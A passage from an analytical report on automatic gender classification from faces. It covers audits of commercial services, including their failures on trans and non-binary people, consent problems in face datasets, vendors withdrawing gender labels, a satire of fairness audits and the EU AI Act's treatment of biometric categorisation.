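Meister and colleagues, who trained gender classifiers to study collections of photographs, concede that their method "reifies the notion of binary gender and grants it legitimacy". They call their classifier a "gender artifact model", admit that the name does not change what it is, and say that they do not condone automatic gender recognition in practice.

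The objection has some force against the way researchers score fairness. Lyu and colleagues give a generator a perfect score if half the people it draws for each request are men and half are women. A generator that drew only square-jawed men and long-haired women in make-up could therefore pass as unbiased, and one that sometimes drew people of no obvious gender would score no higher for it. They also built an improved classifier and released their code, and others can use such tools for purposes unrelated to fairness. Dong and Wang describe a similar problem with race. Researchers developed a way to guess race from surnames and addresses to study inequality in health care, but advertisers could use it to target individuals.

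A study that finds women in 3% of lawn-mowing pictures uses the two gender categories to expose a stereotype. Refusing to count would leave the stereotype in place and make it harder to prove. Neither Meister and colleagues nor Dong and Wang offer evidence on whether such studies make readers more convinced that there are only two genders. Dong and Wang criticize only researchers who mention the harm in a footnote and carry on as before.

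### Measuring bias without a classifier

Asking people their gender is the obvious alternative to using a classifier, and it is the right one for questions about pay, health and anything else that depends on who people are. But film characters and generated figures cannot answer, and some real people will not want to tell an institution they distrust.

Researchers studying films can look up characters' gender instead of inferring it from faces. For *Measuring Gender Representation in Animated Films*, Bamman, Cooper and colleagues (2026) trained software to recognise individual characters in 224 animated films. They took each character's gender from the voice actors and from fan communities, so no program had to classify the face of a fish or a car. Female characters had about as much screen time overall as in live-action films, but the non-human characters were largely male. In a test on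 100 of the films, the software matched about 77% of faces to the right character. Dong and Wang think that recognising the actors in live-action films and consulting their biographies or the character descriptions would probably also beat guessing from faces, though it means using face recognition, which also has critics.

Hand-labelling is practical for smaller sets. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2025), a study of how image generators depict hospital staff, the researchers labelled 15,000 generated images themselves and found nearly all easy to classify. Hand-labelling removes the software's errors but keeps the two gender categories.

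*Strike a POSE* (2026) avoids having to infer gender from images by specifying it in the prompt. It asks an image generator for a man in some occupation and then for a woman in the same one, starting both images from the same random noise so that only the gender word can cause a difference between them. This method can show how a generator depicts women when asked for them, but not how often women appear when the prompt doesn't specify gender.

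Researchers can also label only visible features, reporting, for example, that 80% of the nurses in a set of pictures have long hair. This is more exact and makes no claim about anyone's gender. But it works only if researchers don't then infer gender from those features. Dong and Wang point out that anyone who treats long hair as a stand-in for femininity has built another gender classifier, and a cruder one than the commercial ones.

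## Whether more categories and more varied faces repair the task

Vendors can try to repair a gender classifier by training it on more varied faces and by adding labels beyond "female" and "male". These repairs should work if the errors come from the training data or the limited labels. Critics such as Keyes think the errors come from the task itself, in which case the repairs will remove only some of them. Most of the evidence comes from a 2019 audit by Scheuerman and colleagues, which covered the trans and non-binary people whom Gender Shades could not test.

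### Seven hashtags

Scheuerman and colleagues examined ten commercial services by reading their documentation and trying them on stock photographs, then picked five to test: Amazon, Clarifai, Google, IBM and Microsoft. They left out Face++ because the company reserved the right to use submitted photos for its own research. Google's service has no gender field, so the accuracy figures cover the other four.

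The photographs came from Instagram, where people had chosen the gender words themselves. Seven queer, trans or non-binary contacts suggested terms, and Scheuerman and colleagues selected seven hashtags that were in common use and had a fairly clear meaning. For each one they collected 350 photos, 2,450 in all. They avoided Instagram's "Top" feed, which favours celebrities. Every photo had to be clear and unfiltered and show a single face, at least three-quarters of it visible. They counted "male" as correct for #man and #transman, and "female" as correct for #woman and #transwoman. The services labelled these shares correctly:

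| Service | #woman | #transwoman | #man | #transman | #agender, #genderqueer, #nonbinary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 99.4% | 90.6% | 95.4% | 61.7% | 0% |
| Clarifai | 95.1% | 77.4% | 98.3% | 76.0% | 0% |
| IBM | 98.6% | 94.3% | 97.4% | 71.4% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 100.0% | 87.1% | 99.4% | 72.8% | 0% |
| Average | 98.3% | 87.3% | 97.6% | 70.5% | 0% |

The zeros occur because the software had only two possible answers, so all 1,050 photos in the last column count as errors whatever it returned. More training pictures could not change that.

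The figures for trans people are harder to interpret. Scheuerman and colleagues think the companies probably trained on few or no trans people, and on a narrower range of men than of women, which would explain why trans men fared worst, but they could not inspect the products to check. They also suggest that the trans women in their set may have presented more conventionally than the trans men. The hashtags overlap, since a trans man may tag his picture only #man. Those who post under #transman have chosen to announce that they are trans, and may look different on average from trans men who don't. So 70.5% is a good estimate for that hashtag but only a rough one for trans men in general.

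### Labels that can contradict each other

Many of the same services also offer image labelling, which returns a list of words for what the software finds in a picture. Scheuerman and colleagues studied these labels for 100 posts from each hashtag. The software scores each label separately, which it does not do in the gender field, so a picture can be labelled both "woman" and "man", or neither. Clarifai scored a photo of a young woman beside a statue 0.91 for "boy" and 0.904 for "girl". Amazon scored one picture 0.992 for female in its gender field and 0.612 for the label "female".

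Some pictures got only neutral words such as "person", the closest any of the services came to declining to name a gender. Scheuerman and colleagues see promise in this and suggest that developers replace the gender field with labels for things such as beards, make-up and dresses, which can overlap. An advertiser selling lipstick, for example, would learn more from "make-up" than from "female".

Many of the labels were still gendered. Women got labels such as "actress" and "starlet" and most of the "beautiful" and "pretty" labels, while the labels for men were usually neutral. None of the labels was "trans man". Microsoft labelled a muscular trans man with glasses both "man" and "woman", though its gender field classified him correctly. The software also missed cues that people had put in their pictures for others to read. For an agender person wearing a T-shirt printed with "not cis", three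 services returned "male" and Amazon returned "female". Allowing contradictory labels removes the forced choice, but the company still decides which labels are available.

### Adding a non-binary class

In *Gender Classification and Bias Mitigation in Facial Images* (2020), Wu, Protopapas and colleagues tried to repair the task by adding a third label. They assembled two new sets of web photographs. One had 12,000 pictures of 168 people, balanced by race, of whom 21 were LGBTQ. The other had about 2,000 pictures of 67 public figures from Wikipedia's list of people with non-binary identities.

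"Gender Classification and Bias Mitigation in Facial Images" started with an ordinary two-label network trained on Adience. The network was 94.37% accurate on Adience's own test pictures but 51.67% accurate on a new test set of 1,260 pictures, 510 of them of non-binary people. The researchers then retrained parts of the network with a third output, did the same with a second, widely used network, and combined three of the resulting models. The combination was 90.39% accurate overall and 91.97% accurate on the non-binary pictures.

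Nearly all of that 38.72-percentage-point gain comes from adding the third answer. The old network could not have scored above 59.5%, because it had no correct answer to choose for the 510 pictures of non-binary people among the 1,260. The combined model got 488 more pictures right than the old one, and about 469 of those were of non-binary people. On the 750 pictures of men and women, accuracy rose from about 87% to about 89%.

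It is much less clear what the network has learned to detect as non-binary. The group is small, at 67 people with about 30 pictures each, and Wu and colleagues do not report whether they kept the people in the test pictures out of the training pictures. If they split the pictures at random, nearly everyone would appear in both sets, and the network could score well by recognizing individual people. The group is also unusual, since the three people shown as examples, Adore Delano, Aja and Courtney Act, are all drag performers. A network trained on such pictures may return "non-binary" for a certain style of celebrity photograph. It would then miss a non-binary person with a plain haircut, and might label a man in stage make-up as non-binary.

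The mix of people in the test matters too. Non-binary people made up 40% of it, far more than in most crowds. Suppose a camera sees 10,000 people, of whom 100 are non-binary, and the program correctly labels 92 of those 100. In the test, it mislabelled about 11% of the men and women. If just under half of those errors were "non-binary" labels, so that 5% of men and women got that label, the program would also call 495 of the 9,900 men and women non-binary. About five in six of its "non-binary" labels would then misgender a man or a woman, although the category was meant to end misgendering.

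Wu and colleagues measured bias by dividing the lowest group accuracy by the highest, and treated anything below 80% as a sign of discrimination. The old network scored 0%, and another of their combined models scored 98.46%. The higher score means that model was almost equally accurate on three groups of pictures, but it doesn't show whether a face can reveal that someone is non-binary.

### Scales, corrections and dates

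Wu and colleagues write that gender is an internal identity "not necessarily tied to physical appearances", and they propose replacing the three classes with a scale from masculine to feminine. The measures they suggest for it include the angles at which a person holds their head. A scale would describe androgynous faces better than two classes do, but it would measure gender expression, and a non-binary person need not fall near the middle of it.

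Quaresmini and Zanotti would collect the missing data from the people being classified. In their design, described earlier, users can overrule the program's guess and, if they agree, have their photo and answer used to train it. Accuracy on non-binary people should rise as corrections come in. They would update the program only at fixed intervals, such as once a year, and only after it reached an acceptable accuracy on the new class.

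They also expect any list of labels to go out of date as people adopt new words for gender. They express this as a formula in which the system's usefulness at time t is proportional to A(t)/L(t), where A is its accuracy and L is how incomplete its labels have become. If accuracy rose from 80% to 90% while incompleteness doubled, usefulness would fall by about 44%. The formula is more a statement of their worry than a result, since they have not tested it and do not define a unit for L. According to Quaresmini and Zanotti, another proposal attaches a time to each label, so that the record of a person's gender can change.

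Some people fall outside all of these schemes. Quaresmini and Zanotti distinguish people whom a program has put in the wrong category from people who reject such categories altogether and often call themselves queer. A better list of categories can help the first group. For the second, the researchers accept that some outputs will never be correct, and they leave those cases aside.

### Whether newer models do better

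General-purpose AI models that read images now match or beat specialised gender classifiers on ordinary tests. In *Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition* (2024), GPT-4o labelled 95.9% of 10,954 FairFace pictures correctly, against 94.4% for the classifier that FairFace's creators trained. All the vision assistants tested in *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* (2024) agreed with human annotators more than 94% of the time.

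Neither test can show progress for trans or non-binary people, because both allowed only two genders and took the annotators' perceptions as correct.

A model may not use the extra categories it is offered. InternVL2 hardly ever chose "nonbinary" for people in generated images, as described earlier. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* checked whether such people were instead among the 302,829 images in which the model found nobody of clear gender. A sample of those images contained people in shadow, tiny or blurred figures, isolated body parts, infants and non-human creatures. The model used "unclear" when it could not see the person well.

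In the most relevant recent test, *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) collected 10,318 pictures of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas and asked the participants for their pronouns. When CLIP, an image model from OpenAI, had to choose among 16 gender-related descriptions, its choices depended heavily on hair, and it often misgendered long-haired people with he/him pronouns. BLIP-2, another general model, got the pronouns of she/her participants wrong about five times as often as those of he/him participants. Both models are several years old, and newer ones may rely less on hair.

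Pronouns are a better source of gender labels than an annotator's guess, but they do not show who is trans. A trans woman and a cis woman who both use she/her fall into the same group, so the results cannot show whether a model treats trans and cis women equally.

*Facial Feminization Surgery*, a surgeons' review of operations that make a face look more feminine, describes networks that misclassified photographs of trans women about half the time before surgery. After surgery, the networks labelled 97% of the photographs female, about the same as for cis women. The patients' gender had not changed, so the labels depended on facial appearance. In a separate study of trans women who used hormones, make-up and hairstyles, members of the public misgendered them nearly half the time. These error rates of about half are much higher than the 12.7% for #transwoman on Instagram, probably because people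 who seek facial surgery tend to be those whom others misgender.

These newer results don't show whether the gap that Scheuerman and colleagues found has narrowed, because none of them compares how current models perform on trans and cis people's own photographs. Nobody can rerun the 2019 test exactly, because Scheuerman and colleagues destroyed the pictures to protect the people in them and Microsoft has since retired its gender labels.

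### How far better data can go

The 2019 figures give some support to the case for repair. On the same 700 photos of trans men and trans women, IBM's service made 120 mistakes and Amazon's made 167, so better data or better engineering could have prevented some of Amazon's errors.

Some of the apparent improvement, however, comes from trading accuracy on one group for accuracy on another. Clarifai classified more trans men correctly than Amazon did (266 against 216) but fewer trans women (271 against 317), so their totals are almost equal, at 537 and 533. The most likely explanation is that the two companies draw the line between male and female in different places, so that Clarifai returns "male" more readily. A vendor that advertises better results on one group should also report its results on the other.

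Another source of error is that people of different genders can look alike, which no dataset can change. Suppose a program that uses only pictures cannot tell 100 people's faces apart, and 97 of them are women, two are non-binary and one is a trans man. The program must give all 100 the same label. The most accurate label is "female", which is wrong for three people. Adding a "non-binary" label wouldn't help here, because it would be right for two people and wrong for 98. More data would only improve the program's estimate of these proportions. A new category helps non-binary people whose appearance sets them apart, but the program would still mislabel those who look like a larger group of another gender.

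Scheuerman and colleagues go further and write that "a diversity of training data will not address this bias". That is right about non-binary people under a two-label system, but too strong for trans men and women, given how much the services differed. Better data can reduce errors for people whose faces carry the usual signs of their gender in combinations that the training pictures lacked. It can't help the trans woman in a man's suit, because her picture doesn't show her gender.

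### Videos taken from YouTube

Better data can fix some errors, but someone has to collect pictures of the people whom the software misclassifies. The best-known collection of trans people's faces began with videos that they had posted for one another.

Karl Ricanek, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina Wilmington, was working on face recognition when a student showed him a time-lapse video of a person on hormone replacement therapy, which changes the face over months. His team then gathered such videos from YouTube. Keyes and Austin, in *Feeling fixes*, count 38 people and more than a million frames. Kayser-Bril, in *Face recognition data set of trans people still available online*, gives about 10,000 pictures. Ricanek's web page lists an average of 278 pictures per person, which fits the smaller figure, so the larger one probably counts every video frame.

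The research aimed to match faces, not to label gender. According to *Periocular biometrics* (2023), it found that face matchers began to fail after only a few months of hormone treatment, and that the area around the eyes worked much better than the whole face. The same failure locked Janey Webb out of Uber, and a matcher trained on such pictures might have let her work. Such a matcher would also make it easier to follow a trans person from an old identity to a new one. Ricanek had border control in mind, and told a reporter that he was investigating whether a terrorist could take hormones to get past face recognition.

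According to Privacy International's *Researchers scraped videos of transgender vloggers off YouTube without their knowledge*, the public learned of the dataset in August 2017. The main account was The Verge's *Transgender YouTubers had their videos grabbed to train facial recognition software* (2017). Danielle, whose pictures had appeared in scientific papers, said nobody had contacted her and that it felt like "a violation of privacy". She had posted her video because other people's videos had helped her. Ricanek apologised for any pain he had caused. He said his team had tried to ask people's permission as a courtesy, had shared only links to the videos, and had stopped sharing them three years earlier.

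Keyes and Austin, who are both trans, later obtained about 90 of the team's emails through a public records request, and found that much of this was untrue:

- They found no record that the team had contacted the people in the videos. One researcher wrote in 2015 that it had compiled the videos without written consent.
- The team had approved all 16 requests for the data, from 15 institutions in seven countries, and access continued until 2017.
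- A link to the complete video files, with no password, still worked in April 2021. Some of the owners had taken their videos offline years before.

The university had never put the project through ethics review. From the old links, Keyes and Austin could reconstruct 29 videos and the profiles behind them, and in 17 cases they found names, email addresses or other accounts. They wrote to seven of the people, none of whom replied.

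### Flickr and the price of consent

Wu and colleagues describe IBM's Diversity in Faces as a million faces from a large collection of Flickr photographs, annotated with skin colour, symmetry and measurements of the face, and they praise it as a way to judge how diverse a set of faces is. A company needs varied faces to fix the errors that Gender Shades exposed. But the people in the Flickr photographs had not agreed to let IBM use their photographs.

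Flickr users can license their pictures for reuse, and Xiang and colleagues point out that many dataset builders wrongly think this settles the privacy question. Someone who uploads a wedding photograph can license it without the guests' consent. FairFace, the racially balanced set on which GPT-4o scored 95.9%, draws on a collection of these Flickr pictures.

Xiang and colleagues' dataset shows how expensive it is to collect pictures with consent. They had participants sign consent forms, paid the people pictured a median of 12 times the local minimum wage, and let them withdraw at any time without returning the money. Collecting 28,703 pictures cost nearly $308,500, or $10.75 each, and legal work, quality checks and a data platform added about $450,000. They published 10,318 of the pictures, at about $74 each, not counting the salaries of the 25 staff who worked on the dataset. It is a test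 set, and training sets are often hundreds of times larger. Xiang and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to collect data this way on that scale.

Generated faces would be cheaper and would need no one's consent, but Quaresmini and Zanotti decided against them for now. Image generators tend to draw non-binary people with features such as purple hair, so a classifier trained on their output would learn the stereotype.

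Even when participants are paid properly, researchers still have to decide what to record about them. Xiang and colleagues collected pronouns because people usually share these openly, whereas gender identity and sex can be sensitive, especially for minorities. If one participant in 100 were trans, their dataset would include about 20 trans people, too few to calculate a reliable error rate for trans people even if researchers knew who they were. To measure that rate, an auditor has to recruit people because they are trans and record that they are trans alongside images of their faces.

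## Whether public audits reduce harm or make the task respectable

Better data can remove some of a classifier's errors, but a company has to decide that the errors are worth fixing. Auditors expect that publishing the errors will push companies to fix them. Some critics fear that once a classifier scores equally well on every group, companies and lawmakers may treat it as approved and stop asking whether anyone should label strangers' gender.

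### The re-test of 2018

In August 2018, about fifteen months after the original test, Buolamwini ran the Gender Shades portraits through the Microsoft, Face++ and IBM services again, this time with Inioluwa Deborah Raji of the University of Toronto. They added two companies that Gender Shades had not covered. One was Kairos, which had publicly discussed the first audit, and the other was Amazon, which was selling its face service to police. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, reported these shares of wrong labels:

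| Service | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Everyone, 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

Of the roughly 271 darker-skinned women in the set, Microsoft mislabelled about 56 in 2017 and about 4 in 2018. IBM still mislabelled about 46, and Amazon about 85. Neither Amazon nor Kairos mislabelled any lighter-skinned men.

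Raji and Buolamwini attribute much of the effect to how Buolamwini and Gebru published the first results. Buolamwini and Gebru followed a practice from computer security, in which a researcher who finds a flaw tells the company privately and gives it time to fix the flaw before going public. On 19 December 2017 they sent the paper, with the company names removed, to Microsoft, IBM and Face++, and in February 2018 they published it with the names included. IBM released a new version 66 days after receiving the paper, Microsoft after 189 days and Face++ after 190. Naming competitors side by side also meant that if one fixed its product, the others would look worse.

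This comparison can't prove that the audit caused the repairs. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos on these portraits in 2017, so they may have been improving just as fast from a worse start. Companies also update their software without any prompting, and Amazon was already on its fourth version by early 2019. The companies' own statements are better evidence of an effect. IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their new versions, and Insurance Journal quotes IBM's representative calling the company's dealings with Buolamwini "a very fruitful relationship". Face++, which cut its errors the most, said the least in public, at least in English. The audit probably hastened the repairs at IBM and Microsoft, though nobody can calculate by how much.

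A lower error rate is also only indirect evidence of less harm. It was measured on portraits of politicians, and nobody has counted how many women are no longer mislabelled by shops, advertisers or door cameras as a result. Buolamwini told Congress that all three services still did worst on women of colour after their updates, and that a gap of a few percentage points affects many people when a system labels millions. At Microsoft's 2018 rate, a million darker-skinned women would receive about 15,000 wrong labels.

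### Amazon's objections

Amazon disputed the results as soon as they came out. Matt Wood, general manager of artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud-computing arm, AWS, set out the company's case in *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. This report has already covered his objection that labelling faces and matching them are different tasks, and the reply to it, but Wood also criticized the test itself.

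He argued that the results can't be interpreted without knowing the confidence threshold, the score below which a customer ignores a label. According to ITIF's *Note to Press* (2019), which took Amazon's side, the company's documentation recommended a threshold of at least 99% wherever a wrong label could hurt someone. Raji and Buolamwini had counted every label, regardless of its confidence score.

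Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed* quotes one of Amazon's customers, the sheriff's office in Washington County: "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold." The office was matching faces, not labelling gender, and later added that it used the results only as leads. Its statement therefore shows that a customer ignored Amazon's advice, but not what happens when customers do so for gender labels. Buolamwini said that, according to NIST, people often leave the default settings alone.

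A confidence threshold can greatly change a reported error rate. In its own version of the test, IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, where Raji and Buolamwini had measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only the labels that its software scored above 99%. ITIF cites the two numbers as proof that the auditors exaggerated, and mistakes the 16.97% for the original Gender Shades result. Both measurements can be right, because IBM's figure excludes the women its software was unsure about. Anyone who reports an error rate above a threshold should also report how many people in each group get no label.

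Wood's point about dates is stronger. The auditors ran their test in August 2018, Amazon updated its software in November, and the results appeared in late January 2019. A customer who signed up that week would have bought a different version from the one tested. Buolamwini replied that some customers keep using old versions, and asked how many had moved to the new one.

AWS also ran its own test of the new version on more than 12,000 photographs, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups. It found no significant difference between the groups in the accuracy of the gender labels. The test included 1,000 African American women, enough to detect a gap of 31 points. The November update may have fixed most of the problem, AWS's photographs may have been easier for the software than the parliamentary portraits, or grouping people by ethnicity instead of skin colour may have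 hidden part of the gap. Twenty-six researchers made this last point in an open letter, according to Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition*. Outsiders could not tell which explanation was right because AWS published neither the photographs nor the error rates.

### Repairs that stop at the published test

The companies' improvements to gender labelling did not extend to everything else they sold. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru, Buolamwini and colleagues, 2020) showed this with CelebSET, a new benchmark of photographs of 80 celebrities. The team tested commercial services on gender, age and other tasks, and compared accuracy between demographic groups.

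Two vendors named in the earlier audits had gender accuracy gaps of only 0.25 and 0.50 percentage points between their best-served and worst-served groups. Clarifai, which neither Gender Shades nor the re-test had covered, had a gap of 19.10 points. For age, though, the two named vendors had gaps of about 29 points. With a gap that large, a service that estimated age correctly for 80% of its best-served group would do so for only about 51% of its worst-served group.

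The companies' good results in the 2018 re-test probably did not come only from tuning their software to the parliamentary portraits, because their products also classified the gender of celebrities well. Such tuning was possible even though the auditors had not given the companies the portraits, because the Gender Shades paper contained enough detail to rebuild the set.

The age results suggest that companies fix what auditors publish, but other explanations are possible. Age may be harder to estimate, and celebrities are an awkward test because many of them try to look younger. Nobody had measured the same services' age gaps before the audits, so the gaps may have been even wider in 2017. The sample of 80 people is also small. If they fall evenly into four groups of 20, with equal numbers of pictures, one person whom the software always gets wrong moves a group's error rate by five points.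 It would take about six such people to produce a gap of 29 points, so bad luck with one or two faces is an unlikely explanation.

IBM and Microsoft both stressed training data when they explained their improvements. If a vendor had only added more varied faces, its age estimates should have improved too, unless it had no reliable ages for the new faces. The CelebSET figures fit a fix aimed at gender labels better than a general one. A customer who reads that a vendor has "fixed the bias" in its face software should therefore ask which outputs the vendor fixed.

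Fixes made after an audit can also miss people the audit did not include. By August 2018, Microsoft's service was nearly perfect on the parliamentary portraits, but it mislabelled more than a quarter of the #transman pictures in the Instagram test that Scheuerman and colleagues published in 2019.

Raji and Buolamwini think that a narrow audit puts more pressure on a company than one that tests every feature on every group, because it concentrates on the most serious failure. A company can respond to a report with forty error rates by talking about the less serious ones.

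### Companies that stopped labelling gender

IBM was the first to withdraw. The documentation for its image-recognition service used to list an estimated age and gender among the results for a face. According to Raji and colleagues, the company removed face analysis from its public service in September 2019. On 8 June 2020 its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to members of Congress that IBM "no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software" (Axios, *IBM is exiting the face recognition business*, 2020). *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance* (Meyer, 2020) called this the boldest such move yet by a large technology company. IBM later closed the whole image-recognition service, accepting no new users from January 2021 and setting 1 December 2021 as the date for deleting what remained.

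Krishna wrote during the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd, and he gave mass surveillance, racial profiling and human rights as his reasons. The protests explain when IBM announced its exit, but they cannot have caused the removal of its gender labels nine months earlier. By then IBM had spent more than a year under scrutiny, first for its error rates and then for the Flickr photographs it had gathered to reduce them. In the letter, reprinted in *IBM takes a stand on race and bias*, Krishna also calls for vendors and users of AI to test for bias and have the tests audited. Auditing therefore influenced how IBM described the problem, even if it was not the main reason IBM gave for leaving.

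Google's service never had a gender field, but it did label people in pictures with words such as "man" and "woman". In February 2020 Google told developers that it would return "person" instead, because nobody can infer a person's gender from appearance and because it wanted to avoid reinforcing unfair bias. The first reason is essentially the argument Keyes published in 2018. An error rate for darker-skinned women would not have led Google to that argument, since such a rate assumes that a correct label exists. Google did not give up the task entirely, and its software later inferred "perceived gender expression" for the studies of television described earlier, which reported on groups of characters rather than individuals.

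Microsoft announced on 21 June 2022 that it would retire gender labels, along with emotion and several other attributes. Access closed to new customers immediately, and existing ones had until 30 June 2023. The company cited the risks of misuse mentioned earlier, and said it would keep these features for accessibility tools such as Seeing AI, its app for blind people.

Microsoft's decision is the hardest to credit to accuracy audits alone. Its service had the lowest error rates of the five services audited in 2018, at 1.5% for darker-skinned women, yet the company withdrew its gender labels four years later. The reasons it gave concerned misuse, and correct labels can be misused too. The decision is also evidence against the fear that fixing a product's errors permanently protects it from withdrawal.

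Other companies kept selling gender labels. Clarifai's change log, *Other Previous Completed Changes*, records that it retired its combined demographics model on 16 October 2020 to reduce "the risk of race bias in our own models". It replaced the model with separate ones for age, race and gender. The entry came some months after Raji and colleagues published Clarifai's 19-point gap, but does not mention them. According to Raji and colleagues, Kairos put its service behind a paywall, which makes later tests by outsiders more expensive.

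Of the five companies in the 2018 re-test, IBM and Microsoft have stopped offering gender labels, while Amazon, Face++ and Kairos still offer them. In June 2020 Amazon suspended police use of its face recognition for a year, and Microsoft promised not to sell face recognition to US police until Congress had regulated it. Those promises concerned matching faces, but campaigners had pressed for them partly with results from Gender Shades, a test of gender labels. An ACLU letter from Amazon shareholders cited it, as did Kamala Harris, then a senator, in letters to federal agencies. The audits may therefore have done more to restrict police face recognition, which they did not test, than to end gender labelling.

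### Whether equal accuracy becomes the goal

Raji and colleagues, who are auditors themselves, warn that audits can "normalize" tasks that may be harmful however well the software performs them. An auditor who reports that software mislabels a third of darker-skinned women implies that mislabelling nobody would be a success. The company then has a clear target, and can advertise the result if it succeeds.

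Amazon's response shows the argument narrowing in this way. Wood defended the product by reporting equal accuracy across ethnic groups, and his post doesn't address whether software should label people's gender. ITIF wanted NIST to build a representative set of faces and test more products on it. Both treat unequal accuracy as the only fault the software might have. But Amazon and ITIF had commercial and political reasons to focus on accuracy, and might well have defended the technology the same way if critics had started from consent.

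The danger is greater when lawmakers adopt the auditors' measure. Raji and colleagues point to draft bills that treated an audit as a certificate, allowing a product that passed to go into use. Suppose such a law required a gap of less than one percentage point between groups. The two vendors with small gender gaps on CelebSET would both pass. A building owner could then buy either product for an alarm on the women's toilets and truthfully call it certified. Even so, the software might still mislabel a large share of trans men, and it could not classify a non-binary person correctly.

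The AI Now Institute, which researches the power of technology companies, classifies audits by who performs them and what incentives the auditors have. In a first-party audit a company tests itself, as AWS did with its 12,000 photographs. In a second-party audit it hires a contractor. Third-party auditors, such as Raji and Buolamwini, have no contract with the company and can publish findings it would prefer to hide. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini call audits "poorly defined" and complain of the lack of widely used standards. Until such standards exist, a vendor can call any of the three an audit, so customers learn little from being told that a product was audited.

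Third parties ran the audits of 2018 to 2020, and Buolamwini, their leading author, did not offer them as an endorsement of the task. She told Congress that face-based tools are open to abuse "regardless of accuracy". She warned that labelling faces by gender or race can entrench those categories and take away people's say over how they identify, and she asked for a moratorium on police use. If audits do make the task respectable, they do so when other people quote the numbers without her warnings.

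### The mulching machine

Keyes, Hutson and Durbin (2019) tested this way of thinking with a satire, *A Mulching Proposal*. They write as cheerful consultants to an invented company, Logan-Nolan Industries, which turns old people into a nutritious slurry to feed an ageing world. The company's software searches social media for people with few friends, uses their photographs to pick out those who look over 60, and sends drones to collect them.

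The consultants apply fairness, accountability and transparency, the three standards that researchers in the field most often demanded of software. To test fairness, they assemble 900 pictures and find that the software selects 44.6% of white cis men but as few as 0.7% of people in some other groups. They call this "clearly unacceptable". The company's engineers add data on 3,000 more people, mainly women, trans people and people of colour. The software then selects between 41.2% and 56.9% of every group.

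In the invented tables, the engineers achieve equality by marking far more people for mulching in every group except white cis men, a grim joke that goes unmentioned in the text. The rate for white cis men stays at 44.6%, while the average across all thirty groups, counting each equally, rises from 9% to about 50%. By a measure that looks only at differences between groups, this is an improvement.

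The other two standards work no better. For accountability, the drone gives each person ten seconds to object, and the family has thirty days to appeal, after which the company will supply a replacement relative at a discount. For transparency, the drone reads out the variables it used to decide, including the number of birthday cards the person received. The company opens a website where people can upload photographs of themselves to see whether they would be mulched, which gives it more data.

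In the satirical paper "A Mulching Proposal", consultants bring a system for turning elderly people into slurry up to every ethical standard they apply. They then consider the objection that they have been "legitimising their actions with the stamp of scientific approval", and reject it because, if it were right, the standards would be inadequate. The satire's point is that a system can be equally accurate for every group, open to appeal and fully explained, and still have a purpose that nobody should accept. The paper cites Gender Shades as an example of the fairness tests it mocks.

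The satire shows that equal treatment is not enough to justify a system, but it does not show that gender classification resembles mulching. No version of killing people for food is acceptable, whereas even people who dislike gender classifiers take seriously the case for using them to count women in films. The comparison is closest when a system's purpose is itself objectionable. For example, an alarm that summons a guard when a trans woman enters the women's toilets would be objectionable even if it were equally accurate for women of every skin colour.

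The consultants in the invented audit work with the company, use photographs of employees who consented "through their employment contracts", and never ask whether the company should stop. Buolamwini, Gebru and Raji worked from outside, named the companies and took their results to lawmakers. The satire therefore describes first-party and second-party audits better than outside audits like theirs. A year before the satire, Keyes had asked for an audit of gender classifiers that would help opponents of the technology.

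Other researchers still use the joke. *Slurry-as-a-Service* (2026) applies it to "pluralistic alignment", the effort to make language models reflect the values of many different people. Its fictional product, ValueMulch, lets each society choose whom to mulch according to its own values.

### Stopping a product and approving one

Raji and colleagues answer the charge that audits legitimise bad products by arguing that an audit can give a reason to halt a product but can never justify putting one into use. Suppose a gender classifier is acceptable only if it works equally well for everyone it will label, serves a legitimate purpose, and lets people refuse or correct the label. An accuracy audit tests only the first condition. Failing it is enough to reject the product, but a product that passes may still fail the other two.

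The logic is sound, but two practical difficulties remain.

One is that an audit cannot halt anything by itself, and Amazon kept selling gender labels after the re-test.

An argument based on errors can lose its force when the classifier improves. In early 2018, Microsoft's gender classifier failed one darker-skinned woman in five, which was a strong reason to demand that the company drop it. By that summer, the figure had fallen to about one in 66. Objections to misuse or the lack of consent still applied, and they are close to the reasons Microsoft eventually gave for dropping it. Critics who reject the task itself are therefore right to use accuracy only as a supporting argument.

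Good audit results can make the task seem respectable. Auditors cannot avoid this by publishing only bad results, because they would soon lose people's trust, and because the results that show improvement are also the evidence that audits work. They can, however, state beside every good result what they did not test, and refuse to call the product "fair". They can also insist that lawmakers first decide what the technology may be used for, as Buolamwini did in her testimony.

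## How laws treat gender recognition

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law, bans some uses of artificial intelligence and regulates others. It bans programs that guess sexual orientation from a face, but not gender classifiers.

### A ban that leaves gender out

Article 5 of the EU AI Act lists forbidden practices. Point (g) concerns biometric categorisation, which means sorting people into groups using data from their bodies, such as images of their faces. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* quotes the traits such systems may not infer: race, religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions, trade union membership, sexual orientation and sex life. The list does not include gender or sex, and it has no catch-all for similar traits.

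Being trans is not on the list in point (g) either, so the wording would not cover a border terminal that picked out trans travellers by comparing the gender it assigned to a face with the one in the passport. Laws on discrimination and personal data might still prohibit it.

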